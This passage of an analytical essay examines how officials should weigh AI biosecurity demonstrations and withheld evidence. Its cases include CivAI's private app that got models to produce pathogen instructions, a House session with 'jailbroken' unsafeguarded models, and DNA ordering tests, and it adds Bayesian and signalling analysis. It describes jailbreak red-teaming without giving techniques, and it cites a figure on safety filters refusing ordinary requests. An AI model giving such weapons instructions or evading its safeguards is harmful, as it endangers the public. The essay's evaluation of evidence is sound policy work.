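Griffin spoke to several people who were in the room. She said the box had made a strong impression in Washington, and she described these first briefings as the start of a large government effort on biological risk. In October 2023, about six months after the meeting, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the order also had provisions on DNA synthesis, although it was ostensibly about AI. The order's sections on testing, reporting and federal data singled out models that could help somebody develop a biological weapon.

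The order's DNA provisions fit the story well, because the contents of the box had come from companies that sell DNA. But the main evidence for a link is the timing, and officials heard similar warnings from others in the same months. Amodei testified in July, and Anthropic said it had briefed officials too. Esvelt had given a Senate committee a statement on pandemic viruses in August 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Showing that the box influenced the order would require drafts from before and after the meeting, or an official who helped write the order and remembers the meeting changing the text. Griffin's sources are good witnesses to how the audience reacted, but that reaction doesn't show that the meeting changed the order.

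Trump revoked the order after he returned to office, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, so any effect the box had on it did not last. It is also unclear how much the meeting improved the chatbots. One of Anthropic's founders told Griffin that the company had made changes to address the weaknesses Casagrande's team found. But nearly three years after the meeting, New York Times reporters still got ChatGPT to discuss details of the virus featured in Casagrande's demonstration.

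### CivAI's app

CivAI is a non-profit that teaches people about AI through live software. Its co-founder Lucas Hansen built an app that got popular AI models to write what looked like step-by-step instructions for making two dangerous pathogens. Users could click a button to have the model explain any unclear step. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*, published in January 2026, reports that CivAI had shown the app privately about two dozen times, to lawmakers' offices, national security officials and congressional committees.

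CivAI does not release the app to the public, which keeps its method for getting the answers private. It seems to have withheld much less from the people who see the demonstration. TIME's reporter watched the instructions appear on Hansen's laptop, and Siddharth Hiregowdara, the other co-founder, said the models' answers could be specific enough to use as a shopping list. Such details make the demonstration more frightening to a congressional aide but don't make it better evidence, and she would have learned almost as much if the specifics had been blurred.

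Hansen told News From The States that AI might occasionally help someone create a new weapon, but that the more common danger is easier access to information about existing viruses and toxins. He asked his audience to imagine AI multiplying the number of people who could cause harm. Supporting that claim about uplift would require comparing the app with a search engine.

Hiregowdara told TIME about a meeting with senior staff in a congressional office that deals with national security. Two weeks earlier, lobbyists from a major AI company had assured the staff that the company had guardrails against this kind of behaviour. The staff were shocked when they saw the app. The story comes from CivAI, which wants its demonstrations to look effective, but the reaction is easy to believe.

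The app may have been strong evidence on that narrow point. If a company claims that its safeguards prevent dangerous answers, one dangerous answer disproves the claim. But TIME's reporter saw older models from Google and Anthropic, and the leading companies had tightened the safeguards on their newer models. The app contradicted the lobbyists only if it used a version of their company's model that their assurance covered. The staff could have asked CivAI for the model's name and version, then called the lobbyists to check whether their assurance covered it.

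CivAI calls its demonstrations "incontrovertible" because people can try them firsthand. Trying the app shows that a model answers, but a person without biological training can't tell whether the answer is right. TIME's reporter acknowledged this limit, writing "I'm no biologist". Google's spokesperson similarly said that a suitable expert needed to assess the prompts and responses, and that the company could not verify research it had not been able to review. The objection is fair, though also convenient for Google. CivAI could meet it by showing the prompts to Google's safety team in private, which would also help Google fix the weakness.

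According to Hiregowdara, independent experts in biology and virology had already read the models' output and confirmed that the steps were "by and large correct". An official would want to know who these experts were and what they read before relying on their judgment. TIME also notes that Anthropic had run trials in which outside experts assessed how much its models could help a novice make a pathogen, and that the Claude model in the app fell below the company's threshold for danger. Both findings can be true, because a model can get most of the steps right and still be of little use to a beginner.

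### The House session of April 2026

On 22 April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and a counterterrorism research centre of the Department of Homeland Security held a closed-door session where all members of the House could themselves question American and foreign models that lacked their usual safeguards. *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI* (Nickel, 2026) reports that, according to lawmakers, the session dealt largely with terrorism such as bombings and mass shootings. It is therefore poor evidence about biological weapons, but its design improved on CivAI's in two ways.

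Members could ask the models their own questions, so they could see that the presenters had not rehearsed every example. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. The researchers had also asked a model with safeguards and a model without them to plan the same attack. The first refused, while the second gave instructions. Because the request was the same, the different responses showed the effect of the safeguards.

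The members were meant to conclude that extremists can easily get such models and use them to plan attacks. The session was better evidence that extremists can get the models than that they can plan attacks with them. Gabe Evans, a Republican from Colorado, said afterwards that the models had answered when someone asked how to make a nuclear bomb. Few members of Congress could tell whether such an answer was correct, and a terrorist with a correct answer would still need the nuclear material. The speed of a three-second reply has nothing to do with its accuracy, though it is impressive to watch. Nickel also did not report any comparison with what a search engine would have found.

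The organisers concealed the models' names. This avoided pointing extremists to the most helpful ones, but it also meant a member who wanted to question a developer didn't know which one to summon. The centre could have given the names separately to the few committee staff who would follow up.

### Patrick's powder and Esvelt's orders

Presenters used harmless props in Washington long before chatbots existed. In March 1999 William Patrick, who had developed germ weapons for the US Army until President Nixon ended the programme in 1969, carried a small plastic bottle of powder through security at a House office building and into a House intelligence committee hearing on biological terrorism. He told the members he had also carried it through major airports, the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA, and nobody had stopped him.

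The Los Angeles Times' *In Test, Anthrax Smuggled to House Hearing* reported that the bottle held 7 grams of real anthrax. It almost certainly held a harmless imitation, which Patrick used in his talks. Judith Miller, a journalist who knew him, recalled in City Journal that in 1997 he dropped a vial of simulated anthrax into her handbag as a memento. It is unclear whether Patrick failed to explain the powder or the newspaper misunderstood him. A label on the bottle might have kept the newspaper from telling its readers that a man had carried a deadly weapon into Congress.

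The imitation powder tested whether guards would notice a bottle about as well as real anthrax would have, because a guard can't tell the two apart by looking. But Patrick wanted the committee to believe a larger claim, that a hostile state could attack major government buildings almost at will. Such a state would also have to make the anthrax and spread it effectively, and the demonstration tested neither. Patrick had spent his career on those problems, so his opinion was worth hearing, but there the members were relying on his expertise, not on what he had shown them.

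Esvelt later ran a test that left a much smaller gap. With the FBI's approval, his team ordered DNA fragments of a virus that had once caused a pandemic from 38 companies. In July 2024, he told a Senate committee that 36 of the 38 had shipped fragments, together enough to make the virus three times over (Esvelt, 2024, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*). The buyer had no legitimate scientific need for the DNA. Everyone had acted legally, because no law regulated the sale.

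Esvelt wanted the senators to conclude that the country did not control access to the materials for making such a virus, and his test measured almost exactly that. It covered 38 companies, so one careless firm could not explain the result. It also produced a number that senators could quote in public without teaching anyone how to place an order. Another team could repeat the test after a change in the law to see whether the number had fallen.

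The test left other claims open. Esvelt said that the virus "may or may not" cause a pandemic today, and the deliveries could not settle that. He also said that many high school students could now assemble the pieces, but he had not tested any students. Assembling DNA is only part of making a live virus. The test did not involve AI. It showed that a person who knew what to order could get it, and a chatbot increases the danger only if the person could not have worked out what to order without it.

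The result was clear, but the law was slow to change. In June 2026, almost two years after Esvelt testified, the heads of several AI companies were still asking Congress to regulate companies that sell synthetic DNA, as *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Letter to Prevent AI-Developed Biological Weapons* reports.

### The inference gap

When a chatbot produces fluent instructions, the audience learns that it will answer, and if an expert confirms the instructions, they learn that it can answer correctly. Neither finding shows that a novice who followed the instructions would succeed, or that he would have failed without them. This inference gap is easy to miss because the instructions look so complete.

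Eight months after his White House meeting, Casagrande described the gap in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), which he wrote for a forum that Schumer held. The statement gives a more careful account of the evidence than a box of tubes can. His team had prepared several dozen questions about what an attacker would need to know and asked each one at least ten times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The models answered almost all of them accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always. But he wrote that these results did not establish whether the knowledge was enough by itself, or whether a search engine or a library would have served as well. He added that no study large enough to tell had yet been done.

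A model that is right "at least sometimes" can look very good in a demonstration. Suppose it gets a question right 20% of the time. If a presenter asks ten times, the chance of at least one correct answer is

*1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%*

An expert presenter can recognise the correct answer and show only that one. A novice who asks once has a 20% chance of getting the correct answer, and may not know whether it is correct.

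Errors also build up over a long task. Suppose a task has eight steps, the model is right about each step 80% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the work. If the mistakes are independent, a novice who follows the model exactly gets all eight steps right only 17% of the time (0.8⁸). Instructions that an expert would call "by and large correct" could therefore fail most of the time. With 95% accuracy at each step, the figure rises to 66%, so a fairly small improvement in a model could matter a great deal. Real people can notice some failures and try again, so the true figures are harder to work out.

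Tests of knowledge and tests of practical success have given different results. The New York Times article describes a study in which ChatGPT outperformed 94% of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory protocols. But the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial got no clear advantage in the laboratory from using models. In The Star, Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared viruses to fine clocks and asked whether an amateur could take a Swiss watch apart and put it back together.

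An early attempt to measure the planning stage also gave a weaker result than the first reports suggested. RAND, working with Casagrande's firm, asked teams with similar training to plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had the internet and a language model, and others had only the internet. In his statement to Schumer's forum, Casagrande reported a preliminary finding that the teams with a model planned the operational side significantly better, but not the science. EA Crux Project's wiki article *Bioweapons* reports that RAND's final study, published in 2024, found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. Both findings can be true, because one part of a plan can improve without making the whole more viable. With only 12 teams, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. But a senator who read only the statement would have been more worried than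 the final result justified.

Casagrande expected the gap to close quickly. His team had put more than a dozen questions 10,000 times to versions of the models that imitated older ones, and the older versions did significantly worse. He inferred that, unless someone prevented it, the next year's models would make few enough mistakes to support a complicated scientific project. His prediction was too early, at least for novices, who still got frequent bad advice in the later trial. He may still have measured the models' improvement correctly, but he had not measured how good they had to become before a beginner could rely on them.

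The gap is narrower for trained people. A virologist can catch a model's mistakes and already knows how to work in a laboratory, so correct advice on a subject outside her own field might be most of what she lacks. Palacios said that he was worried about AI in the hands of experienced actors, and Casagrande made a similar point to the Senate forum. A presenter therefore has to say whose abilities the demonstration concerns. Otherwise the audience may credit amateurs, who are far more numerous, with an expert's skill, and imagine a greater danger than either group poses. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), who study biological weapons, complained that headlines about AI already give the impression that anybody who wants sophisticated weapons can get them.

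### Harmless ways to narrow the gap

A presenter can test more of the claim without showing anything dangerous. The best addition depends on what the demonstration left open.

| Demonstration | What it left open | A harmless addition |
|---|---|---|
| Casagrande's test tubes | Whether the chatbot was needed to choose and buy the DNA | Two people prepare an order for a harmless virus, one with a chatbot and one with a search engine |
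| CivAI's app | Whether the instructions would help a novice | Novices try a safe laboratory task with and without the model |
| The House session | Whether the answers were right | Members choose from harmless questions with known answers |
| Esvelt's orders | Whether a buyer could use the DNA | Novices try to make a harmless virus from similar materials |

A proxy, researchers' term for a safe task that needs the same skills as the dangerous one, comes closest to testing what officials care about. Hong and colleagues used one in an eight-week trial. A briefer can't repeat the trial for officials, but can report its completion rates and explain how the task resembles the dangerous one. Proxy results are a better guide to the real risk than other demonstrations, but they are still imperfect. The real task may be harder than the proxy, and a determined attacker may keep trying for longer than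 eight weeks.

Comparing a chatbot with internet search costs less. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), most of them at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argued that evaluators have to compare the risk from a model with the risk from what people can already find online, and noted that the early studies that did so were few and small. A presenter could run a simple version during a meeting. Two aides with similar education would spend half an hour on a harmless laboratory problem, one with a chatbot and the other with a search engine, and a biologist would mark their answers without knowing which tool each had used.

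A contest between one pair of aides would prove very little, but CivAI gave about two dozen demonstrations. Suppose it had run the contest in 24 offices and the aide with the chatbot had won in 18. If the chatbot made no difference and each contest were a coin toss, a result at least that good would occur only about 1% of the time. CivAI would then have had evidence that the chatbot helped, which its audience could not have got from watching the app on a screen. That evidence would apply only to solving problems on paper.

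Letting officials choose the questions prevents a presenter from showing only the model's best answers. But the House session showed that officials tend to ask alarming questions whose answers nobody present can check. A government biologist could instead write fifty harmless questions of similar difficulty, seal the answers and let the official pick five. The presenter would put each of the five to the model ten times, and the biologist would read out how many of the fifty replies were wrong.

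## How far officials should believe evidence they cannot see

An official can test a demonstration by choosing the questions or asking for the model's name. She has less to check when a briefer says his team has seen a model give dangerous help but can't let her read the output. He may be right, but he may also have misjudged what he saw, or be exaggerating because he wants a law, a grant or a customer.

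### What the claim alone is worth

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. A briefer tells her that he has evidence of this but that it is too dangerous to show. She reckons that a briefer in his position would make that claim 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives her new estimate:

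*(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 27%*

In the same example, 20 of every 100 models are dangerous. Briefers raise the alarm about 18 of those 20 and about 48 of the other 80. The official therefore hears 66 alarms, 18 of which (27%) are correct.

Briefers in this example almost always speak up when the danger is real, but her belief rises by only seven points because of the 60% figure.

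| How often briefers make the claim when there is no danger | Her belief after hearing it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 20% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 2% | 92% |

In the top row briefers make the claim equally often with and without a danger, so it tells her nothing.

If 8 of the 48 false alarms are lies and 40 are honest mistakes, screening out every lie would raise her belief after hearing the claim to only 31%, while screening out only the mistakes would raise it to 69%. An official who spends the meeting trying to decide whether the briefer is honest may be working on the smaller problem. The inflated forecasts for Hong and colleagues' trial suggest that honest mistakes are common in this field.

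Nobody has measured how often briefers raise false alarms, but an official can get a rough idea by asking her briefer how many models he has tested and how many he found harmless. If he has called every one dangerous, she has no evidence that he can recognise a safe model. OpenAI has published some reassuring findings about GPT-6.2's ability to invent threats, and Anthropic has published some about Claude Mythos 5's ability to help with new weapons. This counts in the companies' favour, but less than it would if reassuring findings didn't also make a model easier to sell.

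If a warning raises an official's estimate that a model is dangerous, the absence of a warning has to lower it. In the example, briefers give no warning about 34 of the 100 models, and only two of those 34 are dangerous, so hearing no warning should lower her estimate from 20% to about 6%. An official who updates on warnings but ignores their absence will grow more and more alarmed whatever the facts are.

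Several warnings are worth more than one only if they rest on separate evidence. If three briefers had each run their own test, and their mistakes were unrelated, their warnings should raise the official's estimate to 46%. If all three had read the same transcript and agreed about it, her estimate should stay much closer to 27%.

Whether a 27% probability that the danger is real is enough to act on depends on what the official has to decide. A testing laboratory that costs $100 million and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm if the danger is real is worth funding at any probability above 10%, so she should have funded it before the briefing. A licensing rule that costs $1 billion and would prevent $3 billion is worth having only above 33%, so 27% is too low to justify it. The claim she heard in the briefing changes her estimate of the danger, but it doesn't change either decision.

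Officials do not usually handle such numbers well. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, accepting things that turned out to be untrue. An official with those habits may well start above 20% and then overshoot. Friedman thinks these flaws can be reduced.

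### What a briefer's silence reveals

So far, the official has drawn no conclusions from the fact that evidence is withheld. Economists have worked out when she can infer something from the withholding itself.

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why sellers with good products tend to reveal their quality without being forced to. They assumed that a seller may stay silent but can't lie, that proof costs nothing, and that buyers know that the seller knows the product's quality. Suppose briefers are in the same position. Each has evidence with a strength from 1 to 10, all equally common, and wants the official to think it is strong. If every briefer stayed silent, the official would assume the average strength, 5.5, so anyone with a 6 or higher would gain by showing his evidence. The average among those still silent would then be 3, so briefers with a 4 or 5 would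 show theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only briefers with the weakest evidence stay silent, and the official correctly infers that their evidence is the weakest.

Ronald Dye, writing about company managers and investors, found in 1985 that the process stops when silence can have an innocent reason. Managers sometimes have no news to report, and investors can't tell them from managers who are hiding bad news, so those with bad news can stay silent without being found out.

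An information hazard also lets briefers hide weak evidence, although here the innocent reason for silence is danger rather than ignorance. Suppose half of all briefers have evidence that is too dangerous to show, whether it is strong or weak, and the official can't tell which half. The others now show their evidence only if it scores 5 or more. The silent group then consists of every briefer with a real hazard plus those without one who score from 1 to 4, and its average score is about 4.6. The official credits everyone in the group with that average, including a briefer whose evidence deserves a 1 and a briefer with a real hazard whose evidence deserves a 10. If only a tenth of briefers had a real hazard, the silent group's average would fall to 2.9.

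When real hazards keep evidence secret, officials who cannot tell how strong it is will give it all the same average credence. This favors people with weak evidence over those with strong evidence. People with strong evidence therefore gain the most from a trusted outsider who can read the material, since the outsider could tell officials that it is stronger than average.

But the excuse covers only dangerous details, which almost never include the size of a test or of the effect it found. The 1981 reasoning still applies to those facts, and a briefer with impressive numbers would normally give them. If he claims that even the number of testers is too sensitive to share, the official should suspect that it is small. He might have another innocent reason, such as a confidentiality agreement like the one David Relman signed, but then she can ask the company to release him from it.

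The official also has to consider what the briefer wants her to do. A campaigner who wants a law would prefer to hide evidence of danger when it is weak, while a developer that wants to release a model would prefer to hide it when it is strong. With OpenAI's withheld test of GPT-6.2, she should therefore ask whether the experts found more evidence of danger than the short verdict implied.

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that listeners are very suspicious. In a laboratory game that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, one player knew a number and could reveal it or hide it. Players tended to hide low numbers, and the people guessing those numbers guessed too high. So people can benefit from withholding information even when they have no good excuse for it.

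### Do people trust secrets too much?

An official might also make the opposite error and find a claim more convincing because it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on this.

In the first experiment, 97 Americans recruited online played State Department advisers and said whether the United States should back each of four foreign politicians. They learned one good and one bad fact about each man. The researchers told some of them that the bad fact was classified and the good one public, and told the others the reverse. Participants gave more weight to whichever fact they were told was classified. Average support, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.53 when the bad fact was classified and 3.01 when the good fact was, according to a press article, *how secrecy can distort data* (2013).

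In the second experiment, 56 undergraduates at the University of Colorado read two real policy papers about a proposed sale of fighter jets from Belarus to Peru. The State Department's paper supported American intervention to prevent the sale and the National Security Council's opposed intervention, as the Lowy Institute notes. Each student was told that one of the two had been secret. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) gives average quality ratings of 7.46 for papers described as secret and 6.93 for those described as public, on a scale from 1 to 11. Nearly all of that gap seems to come from the council's paper, which students rated about 8 when they thought it had been secret and 6.89 when they thought it had always been public. If the two groups were of similar size, the averages imply that the State Department's paper scored about the same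 either way.

The third experiment used a 1978 memo by National Security Council staff on selling jets to Taiwan. According to the researchers' summary, quoted in *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013), people who believed the memo had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate, and thought the council's decisions wiser.

These effects are modest, about half a point in each of the first two experiments. The subjects in those two were online workers and students, so the results may not apply to officials, who have read enough secret papers to know that some are poor. The subjects could also read the information. An official who is told about withheld evidence cannot read it, so the label might influence her more, or it might annoy her.

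It is also unclear whether the subjects made a mistake. The researchers wrote in *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, in The New York Times, that people inflate the value of secret information because it is secret. Dick Heuer, commenting on Richey's article, thought nobody should call the preference a bias without evidence that a classified report is less likely to be right than a newspaper report on the same event. One of Schneier's readers added that the writer of a secret document can use both public and secret sources. They have a point, because the experiments show that people use the secrecy label but not that it misleads them. But the argument is weaker for AI companies. Government officials have to follow rules about what they can classify, whereas a company that calls its own finding an information hazard usually does not have to justify that decision to anyone.

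Intelligence services try to judge the reliability of a source separately from the truth of its report. British naval intelligence developed a code for this in the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. Analysts grade the source from A to E, with F for one they cannot judge, and the information from 1 to 5, with 6 for a report whose truth they cannot judge. A developer with a decent record that describes a finding nobody else has seen might get a B6. Grading the two separately helps keep officials from rating the finding a 2, or "probably true", just because the developer has been reliable before.

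In practice, analysts mostly give the two grades in matching pairs, such as A1 and B2. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, gave professional analysts items with both grades and asked how likely each item was to be accurate. When the grades conflicted, as when a reliable source reported something improbable, the analysts were less consistent in judging the same item twice.

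Visible redactions seem to have a different effect from a secret label. *Classified or Coverup?* (Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2021) studied beliefs about TWA Flight 800, which exploded near New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators blamed a fuel tank explosion, but some people believe the US Navy shot the plane down by accident. The researchers recruited 2,524 people online and had some of them read three government documents that supported the official account. Half of those readers got versions with black boxes added over blank space, so both groups saw the same words. A control group read recipes.

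On a scale from 1 to 6, average belief in a conspiracy was 2.60 in the control group, 2.32 among those who read the clean documents and 2.52 among those who saw the boxes. The boxes therefore undid about 70% of the clean documents' effect. In a second experiment, the boxes again raised suspicion, and people already inclined to believe in conspiracies did not react more strongly than others.

A secret label makes a warning somewhat more convincing, while visible redactions make a reassurance less convincing. Nyhan and colleagues studied the public rather than officials, and their study concerned an aviation disaster rather than AI. But an official who reacted as their subjects and the students in Colorado did would lean towards believing that AI poses a biological danger, whether given a secret warning or a redacted reassurance.

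### Iraq's mobile laboratories

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had laboratories on trucks and railway wagons for making biological weapons. "Every statement I make today is backed up by sources, solid sources," he said. He showed drawings of the trucks based on descriptions from four sources. The most important source was an Iraqi chemical engineer who, Powell said, had supervised one of the laboratories and had been there when an accident killed 12 technicians.

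The engineer, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, had sought asylum in Germany in 1999. German intelligence officers questioned him and refused to let the Americans do so. They passed reports of what he said to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 of them under the code name Curveball. CIA analysts relied on those reports, the national intelligence estimate of October 2002 relied on the analysts' work, and Powell's speech relied on the whole chain. Each group had a good reason to protect the source, and each passed on less about him than it had received.

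Janabi, the source known as Curveball, had made up his story about the mobile laboratories. The 2005 presidential commission on intelligence found that virtually everything the United States believed about them came from him. Another of Powell's sources was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody took his story out of the speech. The only American official who had met Janabi before the war raised doubts when he read a draft. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, a CIA colleague replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or hadn't said.

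A listener who counted four sources was therefore badly misled about the strength of the case. Suppose he had thought there was a 20% chance that the laboratories existed, and that each source was three times as likely to report them if they existed as if they didn't. Four independent sources would raise his estimate to 95%, but one would raise it only to 43%. If he had also known that no American had questioned that one source, his estimate would barely have risen above 20%.

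The belief also affected how people read later evidence. After the invasion, American troops found two suspicious trailers, and in May 2003 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency presented them as the strongest evidence so far of a biological programme. The American team that searched Iraq for weapons concluded the next year that the trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen.

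The public saw only selected pieces of the case. People could not read the full October 2002 estimate until 2004, well into the war, and even then it was heavily redacted. Dudding argues in the *Yale Law Journal* that these selective releases amplified the government's faulty intelligence and false statements.

Powell could have shared the most useful facts without identifying anybody: whether any American had interviewed his main source, and whether the other three sources knew of the laboratories independently. An official briefed about a frightening transcript can likewise ask who has read the transcript itself, who has read only a summary, and whether several warnings come from a single test.

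She has one advantage over the Security Council. A developer can usually put the same questions to the same model again and another expert can read the answers, which nobody could do with Janabi's memories.

### The case against relying on withheld evidence

Some critics think governments should not base regulation on undisclosed results at all. Defenders of open models, which anyone can download and run, have the most at stake. Once a developer has released such a model, it can't recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. A rule that required lasting safeguards could therefore amount to a ban on open models. Developers would lose their work because of tests they couldn't read or repeat, and they couldn't tell a court or a legislature what was wrong with the tests.

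Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond that of existing technology such as search engines. They reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, and found that most of it was not enough to assess marginal risk. In July 2024, the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open models for the time being and recommended collecting better evidence.

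The critics also object that the companies giving the warnings can profit from them. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage. A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to an Anthropic report on hacking by claiming that the company wanted to scare people with dubious studies until open models were regulated out of existence. Neither man was neutral, though their accusations could still be correct. Sacks belonged to an administration that wanted light regulation, and LeCun's employer had built its AI strategy on open models.

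Skeptics also have a precedent. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. The decision got a lot of press coverage. Nine months later the company released the full version and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI may have been sincerely cautious, and a staged release is a reasonable way to find out whether people will misuse a model. Still, an official who had regulated in February because of the company's worry would have regulated too early.

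Two works summarised in the bibliography *Biosecurity 2026* (Graham, Keay and colleagues, 2026) give officials reason to begin with a lower estimate. One is an article by the biosecurity scholars Glenn Cross and Seth Carus, who think that fears of a biological arms race between states are overstated. They accept that AI can lower some barriers, but argue that the biggest practical ones are still real-world testing and delivery. The other is a count of recorded attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019, which found 33 attacks and nine deaths. Neither work is about withheld evidence, and an attack record from before modern AI can't settle what will happen with it. If the official in the first example had started at 5%, the briefer's claim would have taken her to only 7%.

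The objection that worries me-too warnings least and careful ones most is that nobody can refute them.

People who warn of an attack are right if one happens and can credit the safeguards if none does. Voters are unlikely to work out whether the warning was justified. In *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick ran three survey experiments on covert action abroad and found that Americans only weakly prefer openness and care much more about results. With a rare catastrophe, the result is usually no attack, whether the policy worked or the danger never existed.

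### What the briefers reply

Briefers answer that full public proof could arm an attacker, and that governments routinely act on confidential evidence. Drug companies, for example, give regulators manufacturing details that the public never sees. This argument supports keeping evidence from the public, but it does little to justify keeping it from regulators, since drug regulators do read the confidential file. Developers raise the same objection when the evidence is against them. Google, for example, told CivAI that it could not verify research it had not been able to review.

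They can also say that critics treat all regulation alike. A ban on open models would destroy much useful work if the danger proved small, so it needs strong evidence that its opponents can contest. A duty to test models and report the results is far less of a burden and would produce some of the evidence that both sides lack. An official at 27% could reasonably support the duty to test and reject the ban. It seems to me that the critics' argument limits what withheld evidence can justify, but doesn't give officials good reason to ignore it.

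### Whether costly acts prove sincerity

The briefers also reply that companies accept commercial disadvantages they would not accept if they didn't believe their own warnings. OpenAI offers its specialised biology model only to organisations it has approved. Anthropic blocks some requests about biology, and its filters inevitably stop some harmless ones. In early 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that an experimental set of filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points.

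Michael Spence's 1973 work on signalling gives a way to test this. He argued that employers might value a degree even if students learn nothing useful, because able students find it easier to get one. An act that takes money or effort separates two groups only if it is worthwhile for one group and not for the other.

Suppose that restricting a model costs a company $50 million and gains it $30 million in goodwill. A sincere company thinks the restriction will also avoid $60 million in expected losses from an attack that uses its product, while an insincere one expects no attack and therefore no such saving.

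| | Sincere company | Insincere company |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of restricting the model | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected losses avoided | $60 million | $0 |
| Goodwill | $30 million | $30 million |
| Net gain | $40 million | −$20 million |
| Net gain if officials respond with a rule worth $100 million to the company | $140 million | $80 million |

If goodwill is the only reward for restricting a model, only a sincere company does it, and an official can learn something from the decision. If she responds by passing a rule that burdens the company's rivals, an insincere company restricts its model too. She therefore learns less from the decision as the reward for it grows.

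Safeguards may also cost a company less than they seem to. Few customers of a general chatbot need help with virology, so a company can refuse most of those questions and lose little business. A restricted model can also be a product, as OpenAI's offers to government agencies suggest. Anthropic has since reported much cheaper filters. That is good for safety, but using cheaper filters is weaker evidence of what the company believes.

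An official learns more when a company fails to act on its own warning than when it does act. Suppose she thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that 95% of sincere companies and 60% of insincere ones would restrict a model they had called dangerous. If the company restricts the model, the probability she assigns to its sincerity rises from 50% to 61%. If the company sells the model without restrictions, that probability falls to 11%.

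Some actions put a company at a disadvantage mainly if its claims are false. A company can publish a dated prediction that a harmless test could prove wrong, or pay for a trial that someone else runs and commit to publishing the result, whatever it is. It can support a rule that would burden it more than its rivals. It can also keep its restrictions after a legislature has declined to act, when they no longer give it any influence over the law.

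The prediction and the trial test the claim itself, but the other acts are better evidence of sincerity than of accuracy. Janabi's German handlers and most of the American analysts who relied on him believed what they reported. In the example of the 100 models, a perfect test of sincerity would not catch the 40 honest mistakes.

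## Independent checks on evidence that stays secret

An official who cannot read a briefer's evidence herself can send an expert to check it, such as a government biologist, a university virologist or a panel of scientists. The expert reads the transcript, or tests the model himself, and tells the official what he concluded without repeating the dangerous details. She still has to trust the expert, but she no longer has to rely on the briefer, who wants something from her. An expert can also catch honest mistakes, which a test of the briefer's sincerity would miss.

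### What a checker adds

In the earlier example, the briefer's claim raised the official's estimate to 27%. Suppose a checker now examines the evidence. He confirms a real danger 80% of the time and wrongly confirms a false one 10% of the time. If he confirms this one, her new estimate is

*(0.27 × 0.80) ÷ (0.27 × 0.80 + 0.73 × 0.10) ≈ 75%*

If the independent checker examines the secret evidence and does not confirm it, the official's estimate falls to about 8%. Her licensing rule is worth having only if her estimate is above 33%, so the result of the check determines whether she has reason to adopt it.

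She can also work out what the check is worth. Without it she would reject the rule, which would cost $1 billion and, if the danger were real, prevent $3 billion of harm. The checker would confirm about 29% of the alarms, and in those cases the rule would be worth a net $1.25 billion on average. The check is therefore worth about $360 million to her, provided the decision can wait, which is far more than a few months of a virologist's time would cost.

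### When two people make the same mistake

The jump to 75% depends on the checker's errors being independent of the briefer's. Evidence that fooled the briefer must fool the checker only 10% of the time.

A second expert's confirmation is unlikely to tell the official much if he and the briefer rely on the same test. In the example, 40 of the 48 false alarms were honest mistakes and 8 were lies. Suppose the briefer's test never compared the model with a search engine, and the checker only rereads the transcripts from that test. He sees the same fluent advice, so he agrees with 80% of the honest mistakes, though he still catches nine lies in ten. His confirmation then raises the official's estimate from 27% to only 31%, which is too low to justify the licensing rule.

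| How often the checker confirms a false alarm | Her belief after he confirms |
|---|---|
| 10% | 75% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 80% | 27% |

An official needs to know what the checker did as well as who the checker is. Rereading the transcripts can expose a forgery or a scientific error, and running new conversations with the same model can show whether the briefer picked a lucky answer. Only a new test with a comparison group can address uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than without it.

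The choice of test can decide the result. Asia Times describes a study by Scale AI and SecureBio in which novices with language models were four times as accurate as those without them on tasks such as solving problems in virology protocols. Hong and colleagues did not find a clear advantage in the laboratory. A checker who repeated only the briefer's kind of test would probably agree with the briefer.

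### What government testers see

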